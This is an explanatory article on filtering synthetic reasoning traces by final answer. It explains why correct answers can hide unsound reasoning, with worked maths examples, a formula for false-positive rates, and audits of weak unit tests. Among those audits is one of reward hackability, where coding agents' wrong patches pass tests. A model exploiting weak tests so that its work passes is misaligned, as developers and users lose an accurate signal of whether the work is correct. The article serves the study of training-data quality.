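# Filtering Synthetic Training Data by Final Answer: What It Guarantees About the Reasoning

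## How answer filtering works and why it is cheap

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training, and then adjust its behaviour in several shorter stages. People used to write most of the training text, but models now write a good part of it, which developers call synthetic data. In *K2-Horizon*, a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the K2 Team (2026) counts roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training alone.

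Worked solutions are an important kind of synthetic data. Given a maths problem, a model writes intermediate steps and then a final answer. The steps are called the reasoning trace, or the trace (older names are "rationale" and "chain of thought").

Developers usually train models on traces through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with example responses, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make each response more probable given its prompt. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of instructions and responses, so that the model follows requests. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the output of a teacher model. A model can also be trained on its own solutions.

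SFT makes every step in an example response more probable, including false ones, so developers want to discard bad solutions before training starts. For problems with a known answer, a simple method is to keep a solution if its final answer is right and drop it otherwise, without considering the steps. Most researchers call this rejection sampling, but answer filtering is a plainer name.

### Sound, faithful and useful traces

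Three properties of a reasoning trace are easy to confuse. A trace is sound if its steps are true and justify the answer, faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and useful for training if a student model performs better after learning from it. A model that has memorised an answer and then writes out a textbook derivation produces a sound trace that is not faithful. If a model relies on a false rule and writes that rule down, its trace is faithful but unsound.

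A trace's usefulness depends as much on the student model as on the trace itself. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled solutions to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from several sizes of LLaMA, Meta's open language model. The 33-billion-parameter version averaged 88.7 correct answers per 100 attempts at each training question. Training it on those solutions did not improve its test accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The model had overfitted the training questions, and its correct solutions contained little variety. Conversely, a student might learn good layout habits from a trace with a false step.

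Answer filtering does not test for soundness, which is what most people have in mind when they hear that a data set contains only correct solutions. A trace with a correct final answer and at least one substantive flaw in its reasoning is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct-answer traces that are flawed. (In statistics, the denominator is instead the number of truly negative cases.) *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example. A boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it travels, and it has eighty feet to go. The last step of the model's trace puts the total at 1.6 litres, but the final answer is given as 16, which is correct. The trace is unsound, and it is unlikely to be faithful either, because its last step contradicts the answer.

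### The procedure

The developer needs a set of problems with reference answers, and a generator, which is either the model in training or a teacher. The generator writes k solutions to each problem. Its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, has to be above zero, or the k solutions would be much the same. Yuan and colleagues used k = 100 and a temperature of 0.7, but other researchers use very different values of k. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew 4 solutions per problem in each round of training, while *HEAL* (2026), a study of distillation, uses 30 for its standard baseline and 128 for an additional version.

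A program then has to find the final answer in each solution. Because the solutions are free text, the prompt specifies a format for the answer. Xiong and colleagues, for example, told their models to put it inside a LaTeX box command. A solution that ignores the format will usually fail at this step, even if its reasoning and answer are correct.

The comparison with the reference depends on the kind of answer. All final answers in GSM8K are integers, so Uesato and colleagues needed only an exact string match. String matching fails when the same value can be written in several ways, such as 0.5 and 1/2, so developers then use a symbolic comparison, which tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal. Xiong and colleagues used Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face. In programming, unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs, replace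 the reference answer. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes this variant for coding agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, where a run stays in the training set only if the submitted patch passes the tests.

*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) applies the same scheme to classification. A model gives a verdict on a document and quotes passages in support, and the researchers reject every candidate whose verdict disagrees with the recorded one. They also add a step that automatically ranks the remaining candidates by how well the quotations match the source, but only the verdict determines which candidates are eligible.

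Many of the solutions that pass are near copies, and the next step removes them. Yuan and colleagues listed the equations in each trace and kept one trace per distinct list, counting 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave 53.3 correct solutions per question, of which 5.25 were distinct. The researchers also ran every written calculation through Python and dropped traces with wrong arithmetic, which made their filter slightly stricter than one that checks only the final answer. This check catches errors such as 3 + 4 = 8 but misses true equations that don't belong in the argument.

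Other developers instead cap the number of solutions they keep after filtering. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a paper on a model that answers questions about weather data, keeps at most two per question, favoring those with fewer execution errors, fewer turns and shorter responses.

The last stage is ordinary SFT on the remaining solutions, which maximises the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each solution given its problem. Every token has equal weight in that sum, including tokens in steps that contributed nothing to the answer.

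In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces the name "rejection sampling" to computational statistics. Statisticians who cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution sample from a simpler one and reject the draws that fail a test. With language models, the simpler distribution is the generator's ordinary output. In the general form Lambert describes, the test is a score from a reward model, which is trained to rate responses. Answer filtering instead uses a fixed comparison with a known answer, so its target distribution is the generator's output given that the answer is right, which can include solutions with wrong reasoning. Lambert also ranks rejection sampling among the most widely used and least documented methods in its field, and the variety of published recipes supports this.

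### From STaR to the model reports of 2026

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic loop. The researchers started with the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten example traces. With the examples in its prompt, the model wrote one trace and one answer per question. The researchers kept the traces whose answers matched the known ones, fine-tuned GPT-J on them, and had the improved model write a new set of traces. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

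STaR explicitly assumes that traces leading to correct answers are better than traces leading to incorrect ones, and it counts not having to check the new traces by hand as an advantage. The assumption can be true even if many of the traces that reach correct answers are flawed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the full method scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times the size. The full method included answer-conditioned generation, in which the generator is given the correct answer and writes a trace that reaches it.

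Yuan and colleagues used neither the loop nor the hint. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, sampled 100 new solutions per question from the fine-tuned model, and filtered them. They then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the human solutions and the filtered ones together. This method, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when they pooled filtered solutions from several models. The gain tracked the number of distinct solutions more closely than the total number. Increasing the samples per question from 12 to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions only from 2.20 to 5.25.

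Two years later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter's use in training a leading reasoning model. The pipeline begins with thousands of example traces in a conversational style, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model's own attempts when an automatic check accepts the answer. The developers then sampled several responses to each prompt from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples for SFT. They also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because these were hard to read. For some problems that no rule could grade, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the response with the reference. The developers instructed it to check for agreement in the reasoning process as well as the conclusion, so on that part of the data the check was meant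 to cover more than the final answer.

Developers still use the method in 2026. For *iCoder-27B* (2026), a coding model, an AI agent selected one complete solution per task from those that the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had written and whose code had passed an executable test. *Marathoner* (2026), a system for very long tasks, had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in three agent harnesses (the software through which a model operates tools) and kept the 40,820 successful trajectories, which are the agent's equivalent of traces. That is about a quarter of the runs, assuming one run per task in each harness. *Marathoner* describes these trajectories as high-quality, though it selected them by task reward, which measures whether the task was completed.

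Some projects check more than the final answer. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for maths and search, describes a filter that required coherent and complete reasoning as well as a reliable answer. It kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidates for the reasoning part of the model's general SFT data. The results of filtering by answer alone help explain why others still do it. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model only on solutions that had passed such a filter, and its average over three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, reached 56.3% but is considerably more complex.

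### What a label costs

Answer filtering needs one reference answer per problem, however many solutions the generator writes. Checking the reasoning requires judging each step of every solution. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,473 training questions, 747,300 in total, and the reference answers came with the data set. For the 7-billion-parameter model, sampling took about 10 GPU hours, compared with 82,000 for pre-training.

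Human labelling takes much more work than checking final answers. Uesato and colleagues compared outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final answer only, with process supervision, which is feedback on the individual steps. For process supervision, they needed people to read traces and mark the first step with a major mistake. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of a trace.

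Even for grade-school arithmetic, which is about as easy as such reading gets, the readers had to be selected. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed a qualification test that required them to find the first major mistake in at least three out of four solutions. The researchers later discarded the work of 4 of the 21, about a fifth of the training labels, because those four disagreed too often with other annotators. This left 1,560 labelled solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels, or about six per solution. Yuan and colleagues ran roughly 480 times as many solutions through their filter without employing any readers.

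Step labels are expensive, and they are also less reliable for the traces that an answer filter lets through. On the training data, a mix of right and wrong answers to hard problems, annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915. For the evaluation, annotators read only solutions with correct final answers and judged whether the whole trace was correct. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.34. Part of the fall may be an artefact, since kappa tends to drop when one verdict is much more common than the other. The researchers' explanation is that a wrong answer usually has a clear-cut mistake behind it, whereas a faulty step on the way to a right answer can be subtle.

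Traces have also grown longer. The 395,285 maths samples in the SFT data of *DeepSeek-R1* average 6,094 tokens, for a total of about 2.4 billion. A team of annotators could read a small fraction of that at best, whereas the final answers of all the samples can be compared with little effort.

Labeling solutions by their final answer takes little work, but the rest of the procedure still takes compute and preparation. The generator has to write the rejected solutions as well as the accepted ones, and in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* generating candidates took 6.8 GPU-hours, compared with 2.9 for training. Unit tests require a working copy of the software for every run. Someone also has to produce the reference answers beforehand.

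### What the filter needs and what it throws away

Answer filtering needs a known answer to compare against, as *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), a study of maths training, notes. Most essays, advice and informal proofs have no such answer, so they can't be filtered this way. This requirement probably also affects the mix of subjects in training data. Maths and code make up three quarters of the roughly 805,000 samples in the DeepSeek-R1 data, while other science and engineering questions account for 10,124.

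The generator must also be able to solve the problem some of the time. A problem on which all k attempts fail adds nothing to the training set, however instructive it might have been. Zelikman and colleagues' loop stopped improving once the model failed to solve any new training problems, so they gave the model the answer as a hint. A stronger generator leaves fewer problems unsolved. In *Zephyrus-R1*, 31.7% of the solutions from a model with 4 billion parameters earned full credit and used the required tool, compared with 55.0% from one with 27 billion.

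Even among problems the model can sometimes solve, the filter keeps more solutions to the easy ones. If a single attempt at a problem has probability p of reaching the right answer, k attempts yield k × p passing solutions on average. With k = 100, a problem with p = 0.9 supplies about 90 training examples and a problem with p = 0.02 supplies about 2. More sampling doesn't change this 45-to-1 ratio, but it makes a hard problem more likely to supply at least one example. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which for the harder problem is about 8% with four attempts and 87% with a hundred. Researchers report this coverage as pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled attempts has the correct final answer.

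The effect is large in real data. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) draws on a pool of 45,792 maths problems. A 7-billion-parameter maths model attempted each problem four times and produced at most one correct solution for 32,737 of them. It produced at least two for each of the other 13,055, which make up 29% of the pool. If a developer kept every passing solution, these easier problems would supply at least 44% of the training set. Their share would be higher if some of the harder problems had no correct solutions.

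Removing duplicates, capping the number of solutions per problem, and choosing problems by difficulty all reduce the imbalance. The agent behind *iCoder-27B* took only tasks that the untrained student failed in all four attempts and the teacher solved at least once in four. This removes tasks the student can already do, but the data still lacks tasks the teacher can't solve. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical tasks, the developers sampled four traces per query and favoured queries on which the retained traces agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. Traces agree most often on questions the model finds easy, so this preference is likely to increase the imbalance.

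Some of the discarded solutions have value. Slinko and colleagues point out that failed runs make up a large share of runs on hard software tasks and may be partially correct. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) makes a related point about maths, that keeping only correct solutions removes the pattern of errors around each problem, including how often the model went wrong and whether it kept making the same mistake. An answer filter will also drop a careful argument with a slip in its last line and keep a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer.

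### A flawed trace that passes

A model asked to simplify 16/64 might write, "The digit 6 appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Cancel the 6s. This leaves 1/4." The final answer matches the reference answer, 1/4, so the trace enters the training set.

The rule of cancelling matching digits is false because only common factors can be cancelled. The 6 in 16/64 is a digit in both numbers, since 16 is 10 + 6 and 64 is 60 + 4. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. A sound trace would divide 16 and 64 by their common factor, 16.

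Symbolic comparison accepts the flawed trace, as string matching does. Checking the arithmetic in Python would not remove it either, because the one equation it implies, 16/64 = 1/4, is true. Comparing equation lists would also fail to remove it, because the sound trace contains two divisions that the flawed one lacks. Both traces would go into the training set as distinct ways of solving the problem.

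## What a correct answer implies about the reasoning

A trace that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s passes the filter because its false rule happens to give the right fraction. The share of passing traces that are unsound in this way depends mainly on v, the chance that a sampled trace is sound, and g, the chance that an unsound trace still gives the right answer.

### The formula

Suppose that a sound trace always ends in the right answer. Out of N sampled traces, about vN are sound and all of these pass. The other (1 − v)N are unsound, and a fraction g of them pass too. The sound share of the survivors is therefore

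v / (v + (1 − v)g)

and the false-positive rate is the remainder. For three values of each probability, the sound share comes to:

| | g = 0.5 (yes/no) | g = 0.25 (four options) | g = 0.01 (open answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.6 | 75% | 86% | 99% |
| v = 0.2 | 33% | 50% | 96% |
| v = 0.02 | 4% | 8% | 67% |

Filtering multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by 1/g. The odds double for a yes/no question, where g = 0.5, and rise a hundredfold when g = 0.01. If v = 0.6, the odds start at 3 to 2, and doubling them gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the trace is sound. If v = 0.02, they start at 1 to 49, and even a hundredfold increase brings them only to about 2 to 1.

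Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same model to analyse RLVR in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, but they don't assume that sound traces always reach the right answer. If a sound trace does so with probability α, filtering multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by α/g, which helps only if α is larger than g. The researchers assume it is because, they argue, pre-training gives models strong logical priors. They acknowledge exceptions where a bias in the model leads to the right answer by coincidence.

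### Hard problems and short answer lists

Harder questions lower v, the rate of sound reasoning, but often don't change g, the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer. On a four-option question, a bad argument has the same one-in-four chance of being marked correct whether the subject is fractions or quantum field theory. As sound traces become rarer, lucky ones therefore make up a larger share of those that pass the filter. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step. For the model they compared across three maths benchmarks, the false-positive rate rose with benchmark difficulty.

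Short answer lists raise g, the rate at which unsound traces reach the correct answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and Zelikman and colleagues note that random choice gets about 20% right. Simple heuristics, such as similarity in meaning, raise this to about 30% without any reasoning. Their model, GPT-J, scored 36.6% with example traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning. If sound traces always succeeded and unsound ones succeeded 20% of the time, that score implies that 21% of all the model's traces were sound, as were 57% of those that passed the filter. If unsound traces succeeded 30% of the time, these figures fall to 9% and 26%. They are calculated from the formula, not measured, but they show that raising g by ten points more than halves the estimated share of sound traces in the training data.

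Addition was a much safer task for the same method, because a mistake in the column-by-column working almost always produced a wrong sum. Zelikman and colleagues warn at the end of their paper that tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as binary decisions, yield many poor rationales, which they did not know how to filter out. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues later found in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) that the plain method failed to improve a model on true/false logic problems. They attribute the failure to training on incorrect reasoning.

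### Drawing many samples

Suppose a model never solves a problem by sound reasoning (v = 0) but has a 1% chance on each attempt of reaching the correct answer through flawed reasoning (g = 0.01). Every trace that passes the filter is then flawed. The chance that at least one passes is 4% with four attempts and 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99^100), and it is nearly certain with 1,000.

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula for the sound share, so sampling one problem more heavily does not change the expected quality of the traces that pass. It can, however, change the quality of a whole data set. For example, a developer might sample 100 traces per problem from equal numbers of easy problems, with v = 0.6, and impossible ones, with v = 0, where g is 0.01 for both. If the developer keeps every trace that passes, about 2% are flawed, because each easy problem yields about 60 traces and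 each impossible one yields about one. If the developer keeps only one passing trace per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate, about 39% of the training set is flawed, because nearly every easy problem yields a trace but so do 63% of the impossible ones. With a single attempt per problem, only 2% of the training set would be flawed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed a similar effect in programming. They let models write solutions until one passed unit tests, and the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts allowed. The share rose even though each attempt was independent, because models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for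 the Code Llama models.

Pass@N has the same weakness, because one lucky attempt counts as success. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version trained by reinforcement learning once N was large. The researchers then had a smaller model judge the traces, and counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every N up to 1,024 on two years of AIME, an American maths competition. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Some researchers now restrict the metric for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, and *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests.

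Sampling at a higher temperature can also let more flawed traces through the filter. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 as another way to get correct answers to hard questions. The higher temperatures made correct answers with incorrect reasoning substantially more likely, and models trained on the results were consistently worse.

### Why g is not the chance of a blind guess

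In the table, g is the chance of a lucky guess, but real values are often higher. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) describes an example from designing PrOntoQA, a set of true/false logic questions. To answer whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, a model only had to find the one sentence in the question that ended in "is a vertebrate" or "is not a vertebrate". InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, predicted the labels almost perfectly until the researchers added distracting sentences. When questions contain a cue like this, g is close to 1 instead of 0.5, and the filter removes almost nothing.

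A model can also reach an answer without using the steps it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can solve many of the tasks in ReasoningGym, a collection of generated puzzles, without writing any reasoning. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time without writing a trace, a bad trace may not lower its accuracy much, so g could be close to 0.8.

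Errors also differ in how much they affect the answer. A slip in the last multiplication nearly always makes the answer wrong, so g for that error is close to 0. A false remark about something the answer doesn't depend on has g = 1, and no answer filter can remove it. Filtering therefore changes the mix of errors. If half of the unsound traces contain slips with g = 0.01 and the other half contain errors with g = 1, then 99% of the unsound traces that pass contain errors with g = 1.

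*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines 237 solutions by three leading models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. They found errors in 24 of the 154 solutions with a correct answer and in all 83 with a wrong answer. So 22% of the flawed solutions (24 of 107) gave the right answer, even though the researchers had excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder.

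In 22 of those 24 solutions, the error did not affect the conclusion. The model had corrected it or abandoned that line of reasoning, the error was in a side claim, or the answer was the same regardless. The other two solutions reached the right answer by luck. In one, the question asked how many of a system's eigenvalues lie below 14, and the model wrongly argued that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. Questions that ask for a count, a sign or a rounded figure make such luck possible because many wrong intermediate values lead to the same answer. The sample contains 24 false positives or far fewer, depending on how serious a flaw must be to count as substantive.

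### Wrong answer keys

The discussion so far assumes that the reference answer is right, but Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically meaningless. When the reference answer is wrong, the filter rejects sound traces because they reach the true answer. Any trace that passes must contain an error, so the false-positive rate for that question is 100%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one of these flawed traces enters the training set.

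Other questions have several defensible answers but only one in the answer key. One physics question about metal fatigue required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key was based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. A CommonsenseQA question describes a man who buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. An airport is one of the options, but the keyed answer is a train station, so the filter drops a sensible argument for the airport.

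The rate of 16 in 99 is probably much higher than in school maths, where answers are easier to check. This rate matters most to developers who collect very hard problems because their models have already mastered easier ones.

### Weak unit tests

A wrong program can pass its unit tests if it fails only on inputs the tests don't cover. One task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is to return the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that wrongly converted decimals to integers but passed because the tests contained only integers.

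Stroebl and colleagues sampled at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task from models of varying strength, and 50 per task from MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. They then ran the solutions that had passed the original tests through much larger test suites. Solutions that had passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. This limits what repeated sampling can achieve, because if only 70% of a model's passing programs are right, no number of attempts can raise its accuracy above 70%. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that the same limit applies to training data, and that a weak generator with imperfect tests cannot produce data good enough for a competitive reasoning model. They did not train any models to test this.

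MBPP has about 3 tests per task, compared with about 105 in its extended version. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that weak tests accept the same wrong program every time a model writes it. Random labelling errors partly cancel out over many examples, but this kind repeatedly rewards the same mistake. Zhang also audited 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and verified about 48% of them as wrong. For two other models, the share was 45% and 63%. The remaining failures may come from ambiguous tasks or faults in the extended tests. Stroebl and colleagues counted all such programs as wrong, so their rates are probably too high, although the difference between weak and strong models may well be real.

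The tests for larger software tasks have similar gaps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues in which hidden tests decide whether an agent's patch is correct. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script demonstrated the fault. By this standard, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% were undetermined. Across difficulty levels, 19% to 36% of passing patches were wrong, so the easy tasks were not clearly safer. This is consistent with the formula, because g depends on the tests, and an easy task can have poor tests.

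Other data sets have lower rates than SWE-Gym. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) ran patches from 873 training trajectories of an open coding agent and compared their behavior with that of the reference fixes. In 19.4% of the trajectories, the agent's patch behaved differently on a case that the issue describes, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests. The figure for a second training set was 5.4%. SWE-Gym's rate may be higher partly because Zhang and colleagues sampled their patches from a fairly small model with 9 billion parameters.

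Developers can have a model write the tests, but those tests have gaps too. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on a coding model, describes a wrong patch that passed because the model's test covered only one of the two places in the code that the proper tests covered.

Better tests have so far had little measurable effect on the trained model. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on each version of the MBPP tests, and the results on new tasks differed by 0.2 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches, they detected no change. However, they scored their models on benchmarks whose tests also accept wrong patches, so the models might have improved in ways the scores could not show.

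Tests can also reject correct work, which lowers α. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. For example, one issue asks for a warning message without specifying the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original project. In their training sample of original tasks, 74% of the tasks that the base model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A developer who assumes that repeated failure means a task is hard, and so draws more samples, will often be working on a task with a faulty test. The patches that eventually pass may differ from the rejected ones only in details that the issue never mentioned.

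## How flawed solutions reach correct answers in mathematics

An unsound trace passes an answer filter when its final answer is correct despite the errors. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the ways this happens in mathematics into six categories. The researchers studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, after training it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

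The researchers took 170 questions from four collections of competition problems (AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench) and sampled four solutions to each, 680 in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared these with reference solutions and drafted a list of ways that bad reasoning had led to a right answer. Four annotators with undergraduate degrees and substantial training in advanced maths then read the solutions, decided which were false positives, and assigned each false positive to a category on the draft list, or to "other" with an explanation. The researchers used these explanations to revise the list, then counted the cases. They discarded five problems, one because it needed a missing diagram and four because the annotators could not judge the solutions with confidence.

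| What goes wrong | Name in the paper | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The model generalises from a few cases | Inductive overgeneralization | 21 |
| An error does not affect the answer | Outcome irrelevance | 15 |
| The model ignores a condition that a step requires | Neglected operational preconditions | 34 |
| An unproved assumption happens to hold | Unverified assumptions | 18 |
| An invalid method happens to give the right number | Numerical coincidence | 22 |
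| The correct result appears without explanation | Miracle steps | 21 |

The counts add up to 131. In a separate comparison with an automatic judge, the annotators marked 152 of this model's 403 solutions with correct answers as flawed (38%), and the paper does not explain the difference between the two totals. The annotators started from a list drafted by a language model, which may have influenced how they divided the cases.

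### Six ways to a right answer

Suppose a question asks how many regions appear inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of five points on its edge, with no three lines crossing at one point. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A model that extends the doubling pattern will answer 16, which is correct. For six points the same rule gives 32, but the right answer is 31. The model has generalised from a few cases, and a final-answer filter can't detect this if the training set contains only the five-point question.

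Larger models do this too. One AMC question asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2,023 in a triangular array of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet worked through some small cases, found that a quantity had the same value at 21 as at 1, and concluded that it repeats. The last digits do repeat every 20 rows, because the sum of row n is 2^n − n, but one matching value does not prove it.

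Some errors don't affect what the question asks for. A model that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 will still give the right value for |x|. Wang and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a model had to write the cube root of 2 as a continued fraction, a + 1/(b + 1/(c + …)), and find b. The model correctly worked out that b is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, but it calculated this sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847. Both have the whole-number part 3, so the answer was right. If the question had asked for c, the wrong value would have led to 3 instead of 1.

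Two errors can also cancel out. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model counting the horses in a photograph. It missed a horse on the far left and invented one in the lower right corner, so its total of four was still correct.

In the largest category, the model uses a step that is valid only under a condition it never checked. To find the largest solution of x² = 2x, a model might divide both sides by x and get x = 2. The answer is right, but dividing by x is only allowed if x is not 0, and x = 0 is the other solution. A model that used the same step to count the solutions would find one instead of two.

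Unproved assumptions often involve symmetry. For example, a problem might be to find the largest possible product of two non-negative numbers that add up to 2. Assuming the numbers are equal gives 1, which is correct. For the largest possible sum of their squares, the same assumption gives 2, but the correct answer is 4, from the numbers 2 and 0.

Wang and colleagues found a harder example of the same kind. The problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model assumed that the expression equals 1 at both ends of the interval and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It checked that this polynomial meets the condition and concluded that 17 is the maximum. This answer is correct, but the check only shows that 17 is possible, and the model never ruled out a larger value.

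In a numerical coincidence, the method itself is wrong but happens to give the right answer. The paper's example is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. The answer format can make such coincidences more likely. Many competition questions have a fraction m/n as their solution but ask for m + n, so that the answer is a whole number. The paper describes a model that derived a probability of 9/20 when the correct value was 7/22. Both fractions give m + n = 29. Whole numbers are easier for a program to compare, but many wrong fractions give the same final answer as the right one.

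Another coincidence involved a problem in which each round reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. The problem gave the point's position after six rounds and asked where it started. The model counted each of the three operations as a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Two rounds return any point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same starting point as undoing six.

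The paper takes its title from the remaining category, miracle steps, in which the correct result appears after reasoning that does not lead to it. One model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and wrote the correct value, x = 73, on the next line. Wang and colleagues describe a similar solution by Llama 3.1 70B to an AIME problem. It has seven steps with headings such as "derive a formula", "simplify the formula" and "calculate the ratio", but contains no formula or ratio. It ends with the correct answer, 245.

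A single solution can have several of these flaws. In a problem about two unknown functions, the Qwen model made two failed attempts and then gave the correct functions, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving them. It checked them only for n = 1 but wrote that they work for every n. Later it made a calculation error that did not affect the answer. The categories also overlap, since any coincidence is, in a sense, an error that did not affect the answer.

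### Did the model remember the answer?

The researchers suspected that miracle steps come from memory. The model might have seen the question and its answer during training, recalled the answer, and been unable to produce a derivation that leads to it. To test this, they had the model give only a final answer and used beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs instead of drawing one at random. The correct answer was among the top 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of the samples across the four problem collections. The figure was 83% for questions with miracle steps and 63% for other false positives.

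The "Miracle Steps" paper treats this gap as strong support for the memory explanation, but notes that the result is a correlation. A model can include an answer among its 64 candidates without having memorised it. Competition answers are often small whole numbers, which a model might list as plausible guesses. The model may also work out some answers without writing anything down, as other models did with many of the ReasoningGym puzzles. It would then produce more miracle steps on questions with easily guessed answers, and also do better on them in the test, even if it had never seen them before.

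The comparison also sets miracle steps only against other false positives, not against sound solutions, so it is unclear how often the test succeeds when the model has reasoned properly. The annotators found only 21 miracle-step solutions, and at that sample size a rate of 83% has a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points. The researchers also lacked a full record of the training data. Questions written after the model's training, or old questions with the numbers changed, would be a more direct test, because the model could not have memorised their answers.

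### Flawed solutions under different sampling methods

Wang and colleagues looked for false positives in a wider range of models. They tested three general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. They used 100 problems from MATH500, 90 from AIME (2022 to 2024) and 100 from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection. Human annotators checked the solutions for missing steps, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. Most of the flaws they found were logical errors.

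The researchers tried four methods that a developer might use to avoid flawed solutions by sampling many and choosing among them. Best-of-N scores N complete solutions with a reward model and selects the highest-scoring one. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Diverse verifier tree search and Monte Carlo tree search build solutions one step at a time, using a process reward model to score partial solutions.

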